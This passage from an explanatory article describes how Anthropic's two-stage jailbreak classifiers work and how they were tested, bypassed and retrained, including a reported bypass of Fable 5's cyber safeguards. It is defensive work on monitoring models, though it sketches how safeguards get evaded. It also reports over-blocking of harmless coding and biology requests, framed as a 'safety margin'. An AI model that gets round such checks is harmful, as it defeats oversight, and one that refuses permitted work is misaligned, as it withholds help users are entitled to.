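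The probe has the same difficulty as the earlier output classifier, in that a harmful exchange may begin with perfectly harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues average its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't set it off, and weight each position's share of the training loss by how harmful it looks:

weight at position t = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(s))

Here z(t) is the averaged score at position t, and the sum runs over all positions s. A position that scores −2 gets less than 1% of the weight of one that scores 3. The loss therefore barely penalizes the probe for scoring the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, but it heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

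When the probe flags an exchange, a larger classifier scores it too, and the verdict depends on a weighted average of the two scores. The probe and the larger classifier tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than either does alone. The team measured this on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers whose work was not in the training data. Those testers were attacking other classifiers, though, so none of them were trying to fool this probe in particular. In an earlier study of similar methods that use little compute, Anthropic advised testing them against attackers who adapt before trusting such results. The 198,000 attempts on the final system were a test of that kind.

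Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also reports running the final system on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without letting it block anything. The probe sent 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, which cleared about 99% of it, so the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. Some of those refusals would presumably have stopped real attacks, so the false-positive rate may be lower than 0.05%. The paper puts the added computation at roughly 1%.

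Anthropic describes the refusal rate as 87% lower than the 0.38% in the original paper. The rebuilt first-generation system is a closer comparison, and it refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The two intermediate systems refused even less. The reduction in computation is much larger and doesn't depend on which first-generation figure is used.

OpenAI also screens in two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's first stage is a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation is about a sensitive topic such as biology, while Anthropic's looks for signs of an attack.

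### Newer safeguards and automated attackers

By June 2026, Anthropic was using the two-stage design against cyberattacks as well. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes a probe that screens all traffic and a second classifier that helps decide what to block. Fable 5 is the public version of a model so skilled at exploiting software flaws that Anthropic offered the unguarded version, Mythos 5, only to vetted partners. When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, a less capable model usually answers instead.

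To train these classifiers, the developers started with a set of harmful cyber exchanges and varied them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried them most. They then repeatedly added new attacks from automated red-teamers, which are AI systems that attack the safeguards. The training therefore includes some adaptation, whereas Lowd and Meek tested a single round of retraining.

Anthropic reports that the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3%) on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to exploit known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The benchmark doesn't involve hiding the task from the classifiers, so this result measures how well they catch open misuse. The flag came after 27 turns on average, and the 99.3% figure doesn't show how far the model had got by then. Based on internal and external attacks, Anthropic judges that breaking the safeguards is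 extremely difficult but not impossible.

Anthropic lists phishing that delivers malware among the uses the classifiers should block, but leaves ordinary fraud and scams outside their scope. Separate classifiers cover some of the excluded subjects.

### How quickly the classifiers change after a failure

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Within three days, the US government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. The government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by June 30 the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic restored access on July 1.

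Anthropic considers the bypass minor because weaker models that were already public could find the same flaws. Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers with a wide "safety margin", so they block many requests that are probably harmless. An attack can therefore get some blocked requests through without reaching anything dangerous. Outsiders may disagree about where the margin ends. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker claimed another bypass shortly after the launch and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale that rates a jailbreak's severity by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find.

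The repair took less than three weeks, but it made the classifier flag more harmless requests during everyday coding. Users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive, as The Decoder notes. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, so it shows that retraining can fix a known weakness quickly but is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new technique.

Updates can also make a classifier less restrictive. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Over several weeks that summer, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to allow more harmless uses, generated new training data from them and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released that September, says the newer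 model also has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity.

By changing the written rules, Anthropic could correct a whole category of false positives without collecting thousands of real biology questions. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but it gives no recall figures from before and after the change. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the classifier being more accurate and how much from it being more permissive.
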